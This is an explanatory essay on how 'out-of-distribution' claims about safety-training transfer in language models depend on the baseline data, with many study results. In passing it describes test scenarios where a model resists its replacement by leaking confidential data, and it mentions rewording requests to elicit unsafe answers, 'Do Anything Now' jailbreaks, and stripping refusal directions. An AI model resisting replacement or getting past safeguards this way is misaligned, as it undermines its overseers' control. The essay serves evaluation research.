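# Three Meanings of "Out-of-Distribution" in Claims That Safety Training Generalizes

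## How language models are trained, and what "distribution" means

In machine learning, data is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different distribution than some reference body of data, usually a model's training data. Researchers who train language models to refuse harmful requests, or to act acceptably when carrying out tasks, often report that the training "generalizes out-of-distribution", meaning that the good behavior also appears on tests unlike the training examples. Such a report is a safety-transfer claim. The claim is incomplete unless the researchers name the reference body of data, or baseline, because a language model is trained on several bodies of data before anyone tests it, and a test can differ from one of them but closely resemble another.

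### The stages of training

A language model is a neural network that reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It learns to do this in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The developer runs an enormous body of text, the corpus, through the network and adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the quantity to maximize as the sum of log P_θ(x_t | x_<t) over every position t in a document, averaged over the corpus, where x_<t stands for all the tokens before position t. This formula has no term for harm, so the model is trained to predict a poisoner's memoir in the same way as a chemistry textbook.

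Midtraining continues the same kind of prediction on a smaller body of selected or synthetic documents. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) places it in a "computational middle ground" between pretraining and the task-specific training that follows. Supervised fine-tuning then switches from documents to examples that pair a prompt with a good response. Many developers add preference tuning, in which the model is trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt and learns to favor the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader can be a program that checks an answer or another language model.

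Developers often release a finished model without its pretraining data, so exact amounts are hard to find. But in *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data for every training stage of a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The amounts for their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model are as follows.

| Stage | Amount of data | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | about 5.5 trillion tokens | mostly crawled text, with academic papers |
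| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens in each of two merged runs | selected code, mathematics and question answering, with some instructions and reasoning traces |
| Long-context extension | 100 billion tokens | long documents mixed with shorter ones |
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 2.25 million examples | prompts with responses to imitate |
| Preference tuning | 200,000 pairs | a better and a worse response to each prompt |
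| Reinforcement learning | about 100,000 prompts | mathematics, coding, instruction following, general chat |

The proportions vary between developers. According to the survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), the Nemotron-4 models were trained on 8 trillion tokens in general pretraining and 1 trillion in midtraining, a far larger middle stage than Olmo's. But the first stage is still much larger than the later ones.

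Safety fine-tuning is training, by example or by reward, that aims to make the model refuse harmful requests and act acceptably. It usually happens in the later stages. In the Olmo 3 data, safety accounts for about 86,000 of the supervised examples (just under 4%) and about 12,000 of the preference pairs (6%). Even if each of those supervised examples were 1,000 tokens long, together they would equal about one part in 64,000 of the pretraining text. The four domains of the reinforcement learning prompts do not include safety, yet the model's score on the team's safety tests rose from 65.3 after preference tuning to 83.6 after the longest reinforcement learning run. So data labeled "safety" is probably not the only data that affects safe behavior, though some of the general chat prompts may have touched on safety.

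Other developers do use reinforcement learning directly for safety. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model at OpenAI for showing beneficial traits in realistic scenarios.

Some researchers now start safety training earlier. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, define alignment midtraining as training a pretrained model, generally before any fine-tuning, on ordinary-looking documents with alignment-relevant content, meaning facts, rules or motivations that should influence its later behavior. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, used 41 million tokens of documents discussing the rules and values the model was meant to adopt. The experiment in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) used about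 340 million tokens of stories and mock articles about AI systems choosing between good and bad behavior, a dataset from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). Baines and colleagues used up to a billion tokens, which is still well under a thousandth of a pretraining corpus like Olmo's.

### Distribution, support and density

A distribution over inputs, written p(x), assigns a probability to each possible input x. For a chat model, x is all the text the model receives before writing a response.

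Suppose a help desk receives only three kinds of message, with 90% about passwords, 9.9% about invoices and 0.1% about broken printers. The support of this distribution is the set of messages that can occur, here all three kinds. Its density is how often each kind occurs, which for separate kinds of message like these is just the probability. A second help desk where 80% of messages are about printers, and the rest about passwords and invoices, has the same support but a different density. A request for legal advice is outside the support of both.

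*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) gives the general definition of support: a point belongs to it if every open region around that point has positive probability. The paper also shows that the training distribution leaves the relation between input and right answer arbitrary outside its support. Any answers could be assigned to inputs there without contradicting the training data. More data from the same source does not help, because none of it will fall in that region. A rare input within the support is a milder problem because enough data will eventually include it, just as the help desk will eventually get a request about a broken printer.

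*Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift* (2018) describes a case where learning might transfer from one distribution to a second but not back, because the second occupies only a thin slice of the space that the first fills, and training on that slice provides no data about the rest. Pretraining data and safety fine-tuning data are related in roughly this way, with the fine-tuning data as the slice.

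Whether a prompt lies inside the support of a corpus depends on how closely a text in the corpus must match it. Almost any long prompt lies outside the support if the match must be exact, but hardly any prompt does if sharing a general topic is enough.

### Covariate shift

The commonest assumption about how test data differs from training data is covariate shift. The distribution of inputs changes, and the right answer to any given input stays the same:

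p_test(x) ≠ p_train(x), while p_test(y | x) = p_train(y | x),

where y is the right answer. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) gives the example of two hospitals. Their patients differ in age and background, so the inputs differ, but the same symptoms point to the same disease in both. The contrasting case is a shift in the answers themselves. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a review of work on language processing, offer the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara.

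Covariate shift can make predictions worse even when the supports coincide. In *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007) fitted straight lines to a curve. Their training inputs came from a bell curve centered on 1 with a standard deviation of 1/2, and their test inputs from a narrower one centered on 2. Both bell curves cover the whole number line, so no test input lies outside the training support. But half of the test inputs lie above 2, while only three or four of the 150 training points would be expected there. The researchers first chose among candidate lines in the standard way, by checking each line's predictions against held-back training data. The chosen lines had an average error of 0.356 on the test inputs. When the researchers instead weighted each held-back point by p_test(x)/p_train(x), so that points typical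 of the test counted for more, the error fell to 0.077. The unweighted check had been a poor guide to test performance, but weighting can correct it only where there are training points to weight, so it doesn't help with inputs outside the support.

Claims that safety training transfers nearly always assume covariate shift. For example, they assume that a request for help making a nerve agent should be refused in both English and Portuguese, and both in a chat window and in the middle of a long task. This is uncontroversial for most such requests, but it is still the experimenter's judgment, because Chen and Xia's result implies that training data cannot determine the right answer outside the training support.

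### One test set, several training sets

Hupkes and colleagues recount that, for decades, researchers tested generalization by randomly splitting one dataset into training and test sets, so both had the same distribution. Later work made the test harder by choosing test data from a different distribution. There was still only one training distribution, so "out-of-distribution" had a clear meaning.

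Pretraining makes it harder to define what counts as out-of-distribution. Hupkes and colleagues describe experiments on pretrained models using three distributions: pretraining, fine-tuning and test. The test data can differ from the fine-tuning data but match something in the pretraining data. In *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ask how to define distribution shift for a model that may already have been trained on the test data, and they call designing a better evaluation a fundamental open problem. One remedy they describe is to discard the pretrained parameters and train every model from scratch on the data under study. This works for small image classifiers, though it takes extra compute, but a chat model trained only on its safety fine-tuning data would barely produce sentences.

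An experiment by Baines and colleagues shows how much the earlier data can matter. Their models chose which of five trading ships to send on a voyage. One group of models was midtrained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. Both groups then received the same kind of fine-tuning, on 8,192 examples in which the same ship always satisfied the charter and maximized profit. On test cases where the charter and profit favored different ships, the charter-midtrained model followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit-midtrained model took the profitable option 92% of the time. These cases lay outside the support of the fine-tuning data, which did not determine the choice, so the models fell back on what they had learned in midtraining. Someone who knew only the fine-tuning and test sets could not have predicted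 either result, and might have credited the fine-tuning with teaching respect for rules.

In many studies, researchers cannot check the earlier data because the developer has not released it. Hupkes and colleagues use the term "assumed shift" for a difference between training and test data that researchers assume without verifying.

### Three baselines

A claim that some test is out-of-distribution for a language model can have any of three baselines behind it.

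- Relative to the safety fine-tuning data, a test is new if researchers held it out, which is to say they deliberately kept it and its like out of that data.
- Relative to the pretraining corpus, a test is new if the corpus does not contain it at some stated level: the exact text, a paraphrase, the type of scenario, or the concept.
- Relative to recorded human experience, a test is new if nothing that people had written down or otherwise recorded by a given date contains it, whether or not any model trained on those records.

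A request can be unlike a model's fine-tuning data but similar to its pretraining data. Suppose a company asks a model to work through its email inbox. The model learns from the messages that the company may replace it, and it could leak confidential data to prevent this. Li and colleagues tested their models on scenarios of this kind and called them out-of-distribution relative to the fine-tuning data. That description was justified because the fine-tuning data consisted of single-turn conversations, whereas the tests involved long stretches of tool use. The models also had to discover the opportunity for misconduct themselves, and behaving well meant accepting their own replacement.

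The same request is not unusual relative to the pretraining data. The OpenAI post on alignment midtraining notes that the internet text used to train today's models includes discussions of AI misalignment and depictions of people losing control of malicious AI agents. The exact text of a particular inbox may be new, but a machine that learns it will be replaced and resists is a common scenario. The theme was even more prominent in the training of Li and colleagues' midtrained models, because the document their midtraining was based on discusses fear of termination and how it can distort judgment.

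The choice of baseline matters because safety-transfer results are used as evidence in a dispute about whether AI capabilities generalize further than alignment. Pessimists think a model's skills will carry over to situations unlike its training but its good conduct will not, which would leave a competent system without reliable restraint. Developers have to rely on some transfer on any view, since, as Baines and colleagues note, they cannot demonstrate every behavior they want in every setting. Optimists can point to results like that of Jagadeesh and colleagues, who report alignment gains that "generalize beyond the domains used for training". If those domains were new only relative to the reinforcement learning scenarios, the pretraining data may already have included many descriptions of decent conduct in them. The result would then show that training in some familiar areas improves behavior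 in other familiar areas. That would count against the view that safety training affects behavior only on its own examples, but it would not cover the pessimists' harder cases, which are situations absent from the pretraining corpus and perhaps from any human record.

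## New relative to the safety fine-tuning data

The narrowest of the three baselines is the data that developers use for safety fine-tuning. Holding a test out of this data means keeping similar prompts out too, so an exact definition must specify which feature makes prompts similar. A prompt is held out with respect to a feature if no prompt in the safety fine-tuning data has the same value for that feature. For example, if the feature is language and the data contains no Slovenian, every Slovenian prompt is held out, even a translation of an English prompt in the data.

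This definition doesn't mention pretraining. A held-out prompt could appear word for word on a thousand web pages in the pretraining corpus.

### What researchers hold out

Suppose a model's safety fine-tuning data consists of questions about breaking into houses, typed in English in a chat window and paired with refusals. Researchers could hold out any of the following, listed roughly in order of distance from that data.

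| Held out | Example of a test | What the test shares with the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Individual prompts | a different question about burglary | topic, style, language, setting |
| Wording or format | a training question rewritten as a scene in a film script | topic, language, setting |
| Harm category | a request for a phishing email | language, setting, often style |
| Language | a question about burglary in Slovenian | topic, setting |
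| Whole setting | an email asks an agent that controls smart locks to open a stranger's door | perhaps the topic |

The least demanding version of this test holds out only individual prompts. *HARC* (2026), which compares several ways of training models to refuse, describes one of its preference datasets as overlapping with the attack tests "in topic but not in exact prompt". A model could do well on such tests just by learning which topics to refuse.

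Changing the wording of harmful requests has little effect on the average rate of unsafe answers, but it can change whether a particular request gets one. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) sent 370 harmful requests to five models from 2024 and 2025, each in its original English and as a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. The average rate of unsafe answers stayed between 8% and 13% for every form. But 5% to 13% of the requests, depending on the model, got a safe answer in the original wording and an unsafe one in at least one other form. Random variation between runs doesn't explain this, because when the researchers sent the original wording to two of the models five times, the safety verdict never changed. Rewording also made the models refuse some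 harmless requests they had previously answered, so the instability may not be specific to safety.

Harm categories are harder to hold out because one request can belong to several. Malware that steals bank details is both cybercrime and fraud. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) used a language model to label each request with every category that applied. The researchers kept requests that belonged to one category but not a second, checked by hand that none from the second remained, and tested on the second. Their experiment removed parameters from models instead of training them, but the same filter would work on training data. They concluded that models produce different types of harm through a shared mechanism. If that's right, a held-out category may be less new to the model than its label suggests.

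Some tests that researchers call out-of-distribution use only categories that also appear in training. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) applies the term to SORRY-Bench, a public set of requests that models should refuse, but maps the benchmark's classes onto the five categories used in training. The paper measures transfer between categories separately.

For language, the clearest evidence comes from Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They took a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with its refusals disabled and trained it to refuse again using 2,889 English preference pairs. The rate of harmful answers fell from 81.1% to 0.05% in English and from 49.8% to 1.4% in German, but only from 73.3% to 19.8% in Slovenian. Neither German nor Slovenian appeared in the preference pairs, yet the training carried over much better to German. Greater size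 did not help, since an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same pairs gave harmful answers to only 2.1% of the Slovenian requests.

Researchers change the whole setting when they train a model in chat and test it as an agent. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), for example, trained on 80 harmful requests that involved no tools and tested on 296 different requests that involved tools.

### Herd's objection to a two-way split

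Seth Herd (2026), in *Broadening the training set for alignment*, argues that dividing tests into in-distribution and out-of-distribution is too coarse, because what matters is how far outside the training data a test lies, and in which directions. His example is a network that learns to recognize forks, and he pictures its training images as an island on a map.

A training fork photographed from an angle held out of training is on the island, and a new but similar fork is near the shore. Herd puts most safety tests near the shore too, as technically out-of-distribution "but not by much". If the training forks have three or five tines, a four-tined fork is in a lake, with training data all around it. A six-tined fork is in a bay, because its material, shape and lighting are familiar but it has more tines than any training fork. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a transparent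 table, is out at sea. The hope that a model trained as a chatbot will behave well when running the world relies on generalization that Herd would also put at sea.

Krasnodębska and colleagues' results fit this picture. When they trained the larger Llama model on eleven European languages and held out English, it gave harmful answers to only 2.4% of English requests. The training languages roughly surrounded English, whereas Slovenian had been far outside the training data when English was the only training language. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the eleven-language dataset was also eleven times larger, and English is probably the language the model knew best from pretraining.

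A language model's internal representations have thousands of dimensions, and researchers haven't agreed on which ones matter for safe behavior. It's therefore hard to say in advance whether a given test falls in a gap between the safety fine-tuning examples or outside their range.

### Measuring the shift with a classifier

Researchers can at least check whether their test prompts differ from their training prompts. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) did this as part of an experiment on the order in which models see safety data. They used three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, all with their safety guardrails removed. They started with 92,840 pairs of responses from two public datasets and discarded most of them, often because the supposedly better response was itself harmful. This left 10,931 pairs for training, each with a safe and an unsafe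 response to the same prompt.

Standard preference tuning takes the pairs in random order. Kumar and colleagues instead went from easy to hard. They had each model respond to every prompt before training, and used a second network to turn texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The score for each pair was

m = cos(e_model, e_safe) − cos(e_model, e_unsafe),

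where cos measures how closely two embeddings point the same way. A high score means that the model's own response already resembled the safe one, so the pair is easy. The researchers split the sorted pairs into three stages. Each stage began with its easiest pairs and gradually admitted harder ones, with about half available after a quarter of the stage.

They then tested the models on AdvBench, SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI, three public benchmarks of harmful requests. The rate of harmful responses, averaged over models and benchmarks, was 84.9% before training, 23.5% after standard preference tuning and 9.9% after training from easy to hard.

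The team used a classifier two-sample test to show that the benchmarks were out-of-distribution. A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could have come from the same distribution, a hypothesis that *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) writes as P = Q. In the classifier version, researchers train a simple model to predict which set each item came from. If the model beats chance on items it wasn't trained on, the two distributions differ.

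Kumar and colleagues report the result as an AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen benchmark prompt a higher "benchmark" score than a randomly chosen training prompt. For example, if three benchmark prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three training prompts score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the benchmark prompt has the higher score in eight of the nine pairings. The AUC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

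The classifier separated benchmark prompts from training prompts with an AUC of 0.998 for AdvBench, 0.978 for SORRY-Bench and 0.964 for HEx-PHI. When the team split the training data in half and used the classifier to tell the halves apart, the AUC was 0.503. Results were similar with a second embedding network. So the benchmark prompts clearly differ from the training prompts.

But an AUC doesn't show how the two sets of prompts differ. The AdvBench prompts that the paper quotes are commands, such as to develop a script that spreads malware, while the training prompts it quotes are questions, such as how to hide a license plate to get free gas. A classifier could separate these largely by style, so an AUC of 0.998 is compatible with a change of wording alone, which is near the shore on Herd's map.

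The team also compared the subjects of the prompts by having a language model sort the prompts into harm categories. Malware and cyberattacks made up 2.1% of the training prompts and 11.8% of the benchmark prompts. In this category, the rate of harmful responses was 24.2% with standard preference tuning and 3.8% with the easy-to-hard method. These figures compare two training methods, not a model before and after safety training.

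Malware was rare in the training data, but the team did not hold it out. If malware made up 2.1% of the roughly 7,400 pairs used to train each model, each training set had about 155 malware examples. Every other category in the benchmarks also appeared in training. The training data and the benchmarks therefore have the same support at the level of categories but differ in density, which is the milder kind of shift.

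The new method seems to have removed about three quarters of the remaining harmful responses in both thinly and better-covered categories. Across all categories with under 5% of the training prompts, the rate of harmful responses fell from 29.7% to 7.5%, a 75% reduction. In the better-covered categories it fell from 16.5% to 4.4%, a 73% reduction. Kumar and colleagues emphasize that the improvement was largest where training data was thinnest. That is true in percentage points (22.2 versus 12.1), but the difference arises because the thinly covered categories started with a higher rate.

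The study also supports Herd's point that distance matters. On held-out pairs from the same dataset as the training pairs, the two methods did about equally well. The Qwen3 model preferred the safe response in 86.1% of pairs after standard tuning and 88.8% after the easy-to-hard method. On AdvBench, its harmful response rate was 45.9% after standard tuning and 9.7% after the easy-to-hard method. Someone who had held out only individual prompts would have missed most of this difference.

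### The likelihood ratio

A classifier compares two sets of prompts. Another measure gives a score to a single text, using the fine-tuned model and the pretrained base model that developers started from. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, define it as

S(x) = p_base(x) / p_tuned(x),

where each p is the probability that a model assigns to the whole text, found by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Fine-tuning raises the probability of texts like the fine-tuning data, so S is low for those texts and high for others.

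Suppose a model is fine-tuned on legal documents. The base model gives a long contract clause a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, and the fine-tuned model gives it 10⁻³⁶, so S is 10⁻⁴. For a short line from a recipe, the probabilities are 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹⁴, so S is 100. The ratio correctly identifies the recipe as the text unlike the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model's probability alone would be misleading. It is far higher for the recipe than for the clause, but only because the recipe is shorter and each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one.

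Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem when they used long newsgroup posts as the familiar data and short film-review sentences as the unfamiliar data. Plain probability had an AUC of 0.008, meaning it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round, while the ratio had an AUC of 1.000.

The ratio is closely related to the classifier test. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) shows that the likelihood ratio between two samples equals the classifier's odds multiplied by a known constant. When the samples are the same size, the constant is 1, so if an ideal classifier is 80% sure that a prompt came from a benchmark, the prompt is four times as likely under the benchmark's distribution as under the training data's. Kumar and colleagues compared a benchmark with the training data, while S compares general language, as represented by the base model, with the fine-tuning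 data.

Zhang and colleagues built their measure to detect off-topic inputs, such as spam or a history question sent to a mathematics model. They did not test it on safety training, and it may not work well there. It works poorly on short questions, and many harmful requests are a single sentence. When the team used a mathematics model to separate competition problems from everyday yes-or-no questions, the ratio for the question alone had an AUC of 0.13. The AUC rose to 0.75 when the model wrote an answer and they took the ratio for that answer given the question. Also, the preference-tuning formula that Kumar and colleagues use contains only the probability of a response given a prompt. It doesn't directly train the model on which prompts are typical, so any change in a prompt's probability would be a side effect.

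### What success on a held-out test establishes

The fall from 84.9% to 23.5% in Kumar and colleagues' study shows that the training generalized beyond its own examples, so the models had not just memorized which training prompts to refuse.

Better scores on held-out prompts do not show where the behavior came from, because two explanations predict them. The preference pairs may have taught the models a general rule about harm. Or the models may already have been able to recognize harmful requests and write refusals, and the pairs may only have made them do so more often.

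The results on language show that earlier training must supply at least part of the behavior. Training on 2,889 English pairs cut harmful answers in Slovenian by nearly three quarters, even though those pairs could not have taught the model what a Slovenian sentence means. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, cites evidence that safety training mainly helps in languages well represented in pretraining.

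The way researchers remove guardrails provides further evidence. As Krasnodębska and colleagues explain, researchers usually compare a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless instructions, take the average difference as a "refusal direction", and delete that direction from the model's computation. Most of what the model learned in pretraining and in its original safety training presumably survives. So Kumar and colleagues probably overstate their case when they write that safety in their stripped models "must be learned entirely through alignment training".

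Their appendix shows how much the starting model matters. After standard preference tuning, the harmful response rate on HEx-PHI was 22.1% for the stripped Llama model and 0.7% for the original release with its guardrails intact. The preference data and training settings were the same, so the difference came from what the model had learned earlier. Someone who saw only the preference data and the 0.7% could easily have attributed the low rate entirely to that data.

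To separate the contributions, researchers would have to keep the safety data fixed and vary the earlier training. Baines and colleagues did this with their trading ships, but they varied only midtraining. Doing the same for pretraining would mean training several large models from scratch, which few teams can afford.

### Undisclosed data and leaked benchmarks

Researchers can hold a test out only if they know what is in the safety fine-tuning data, which developers often keep private. Four of the five models that Zhou and colleagues tested came from OpenAI or Google, which have not published the safety data for them. Outsiders can't tell whether the reworded requests were new to those models, so any claim that they were would rest on an assumed shift. The same problem affects Kumar and colleagues' experiment indirectly, because they know their own preference pairs but not everything the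 original developers used before someone removed the guardrails.

When a model's training data is public, researchers can check it for overlap with test questions. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) searched all of an Olmo 3 model's fine-tuning data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data for overlap with benchmarks. *Alignment Pretraining* uses a fine-tuning recipe that follows Olmo 3's and lists 10,957 supervised examples from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that models should decline. A model trained with this recipe has therefore seen examples closely related to CoCoNot's own test questions.

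A benchmark that was new when it was published can end up in later training data. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports searching public training datasets for test items and finding 6.3% of HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, in the safety dataset WildJailbreak. A collection of a million real chatbot conversations contained 90.3% of a benchmark of "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks, presumably because users had pasted in the same well-known prompts. The Tulu 3 team excluded that collection and cleaned the WildJailbreak data before using it.

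Other safety teams have found benchmark items in their own training data. *Baszta* (2026), which presents a classifier for unsafe Polish text, reports that its training corpus included the test questions of PL-Guard, which would otherwise have been the ideal outside benchmark. Only four of the six candidate benchmarks passed the audit. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a filter for malicious prompts. Its developers tried to remove benchmark items from the training data, but 21.3% of one benchmark still overlapped with that data afterwards.

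Searching for exact text also misses paraphrases and translations, so *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) searched for similar meaning as well. It removed 20,671 samples, only about 0.09% of the data for the later training stages, but these matched questions in 22 of the 30 benchmarks checked. Developers may not notice such leaks from the scores alone. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) discloses a leak of paraphrased questions from a science benchmark, which raised scores so gradually that the gains looked like ordinary progress.

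The problem appears to be growing, at least for tests of capability. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes asking Kimi K3.1 Pro, a recent Chinese model, to list the instructions for 66 computing tasks. For 34 of them, the model included rules that appeared only in the hidden tests, compared with 6 for its predecessor. The timing of a leak matters too. When building Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues focused on cleaning the midtraining data because earlier research suggested that models memorize most strongly near the end of training. Safety fine-tuning comes after midtraining, so a safety test that leaks into the fine-tuning data could do more damage.

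A two-sample test does little to detect leaks. If 1% of a benchmark's prompts were also in the training data, an AUC close to 1 would barely change. Researchers have to search for individual matches, including paraphrases and translations, before calling a benchmark held out.

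## Absent from the pretraining corpus

The second baseline is the pretraining corpus. Whether a test is absent from it depends on how similar a text must be to count as a match, so a claim of absence has to state that threshold.

### Levels of absence

Suppose researchers write a test this morning in which an AI agent orders stock for a hospital pharmacy. In an email, the agent's manager says the manufacturer has recalled a batch of insulin and tells the agent to relabel the batch and ship it before an audit. The agent passes if it refuses.

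| Level | The test is present if the corpus contains | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | the same words in the same order | absent |
| Paraphrase | the same situation and request in other words or another language | probably absent |
| Type of scenario | someone ordered to pass off a recalled or faulty product as sound | present, in news reports, court records and fiction |
| Concept | recalls, fraud, audits | present |
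| Surface form | text laid out like this, as an email returned by a software tool | depends on how many agent logs the corpus includes |

The first four levels run from strict to loose, so a test present at one level is also present at the looser ones. Surface form, which covers spelling, layout and style, varies independently of those four. If researchers put a typo in every word, the text changes but the scenario doesn't. If they paste an old news story into a tool's output, only the layout is new.

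For claims that safety training generalizes, the type of scenario usually matters most, because a model could learn how a decent employee responds to an unethical order from any story about such an order, whatever its wording.

### Exact matches and density

*LMD3* (Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues, 2024) used the strictest level. They split the Pile, an open pretraining corpus, into about 3.5 billion segments of roughly 50 words. A query was in-distribution if they had taken it directly from the corpus, and out-of-distribution otherwise. Random segments of the Pile were therefore in-distribution, and the 14,042 test questions of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, were out-of-distribution.

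This rule is easy to apply, but under it a close paraphrase of a segment counts as new, just like a text on a subject absent from the corpus. The rule is therefore a poor guide to what training has taught a model, as another experiment by the same team shows. They reworded 1,000 MMLU test questions three times each, mixed the rewordings into about 100,000 examples, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the mixture. Accuracy on the original questions rose even when the data contained no exact copies, so the model had benefited from texts that an exact-match rule would ignore.

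Whether a prompt counts as absent from the corpus also depends on how the researchers divide the corpus into segments. Nearly every word of a new prompt would match something if each segment were a single word, but no prompt would match if the whole corpus were one segment.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues' main proposal was a graded measure, kernel density estimation. They turn every segment into an embedding, do the same for the query, and compute

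density(q) = (1/n) Σ K_h(x, q),

where the sum runs over all n segments x. The kernel K_h is largest when x and q coincide and shrinks as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth h. With a Gaussian kernel, a segment at distance d contributes exp(−d²/2h²).

The bandwidth works much like the choice of level. With h = 0.5, the wide setting that the team used for the Pile, a paraphrase at distance 0.5 from the query contributes 0.61, compared with 1 for an exact copy. With h = 0.1, their narrow setting, the same paraphrase contributes about four millionths, so the measure almost becomes a test for exact copies.

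Summing over 3.5 billion segments for every query would take too much computation, so the researchers used the 1,000 nearest segments and a random sample of 10,000 others, weighting each group by the share of the corpus it represented. The neighbors got so little weight that the random sample dominated the sum, so the researchers also reported the neighbors separately.

They then compared density with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, using a model trained on the Pile. The model tended to predict segments from the Pile better when they had more close neighbors. For MMLU, density did not predict perplexity on the questions (p = 0.95), although it was weakly related to perplexity on the correct answers. So density describes a test more informatively than "in" or "out", but it is only a rough guide to what the model has learned.

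### Why absence is hard to establish

Researchers can prove that a text is in the corpus by finding a single match, but to prove that it is absent they need to search the whole corpus with a method that detects every form the text could take.

Most developers do not release the corpus. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 criteria for disclosing how models were pretrained. No release met the criterion on overlap between training and test data. Of the 27 that offered the model's parameters but only limited access to data and code, none adequately described the mix of subject areas in its corpus. Disclosure is not improving, either. Later releases in a family met fewer criteria than their predecessors in 11 of 24 comparisons and more in six.

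Even open data is hard to search when there is so much of it. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* searched Olmo 3's data for benchmark overlap but covered only 1% of the pretraining data. Embedding the text alone took about two days on eight high-end processors.

Reworded copies are even harder to find. One problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. The researchers found a function in Olmo 3's data that does the same job with different variable names and a different description. They called such pairs semantic duplicates, meaning that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. No single filter that developers commonly use removed more than 6.5% of these pairs.

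*K2-Horizon* (2026), the developers' own report on a family of open models, describes searching the training data for runs of eight tokens shared with benchmark questions, and warns that this will not find paraphrased or translated items. Translated items are a growing problem because developers now translate training data in bulk. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) presents a trillion-token pretraining corpus translated across 36 languages, and benchmark items were not removed from the released version. An English test question in the source documents could therefore reappear in dozens of languages, where a search for the English words would miss it.

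Researchers without the corpus sometimes test the model instead. A common score, Min-K% Prob, averages the log-probabilities of the least likely fifth of a text's tokens, on the assumption that a text from training contains fewer very unlikely tokens. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, tried it on 429 documents from the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee. They could check the results for OLMo-2, an earlier Olmo model, because its corpus has a searchable index. The score mostly sorted documents by period and type. Among documents of the same year and type, it did not separate those in the corpus from those that the search failed to find. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) describes an underlying difficulty. Language is repetitive, so a model may predict an unseen text as well as one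 it trained on.

### Training cutoff dates

The most common substitute for searching a corpus is comparing the test's date with the date data collection ended. The reasoning is that if a developer stopped collecting data in June, a test written in July must be absent.

Stated cutoffs are an unreliable basis for judging what was absent from the pretraining data. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code generation, found no stated cutoff for models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai or Moonshot. Some developers give separate dates for different training stages. Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining data runs to September 2025, and its later training data runs to May 2026. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When asked about a meeting between Biden and Xi in 2023, the model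 replied that it knew of none. When the instructions gave its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly dated the meeting to November 15, though the researchers note that it could have guessed from earlier news.

Paleka and colleagues recommend using the model's release date as the strict limit, since nothing written later can have shaped its parameters. The reasoning is sound, but this limit leaves little material for testing. According to *Beyond Passing Tests*, some stated cutoffs now fall in mid-2026, so later material covers only a few months.

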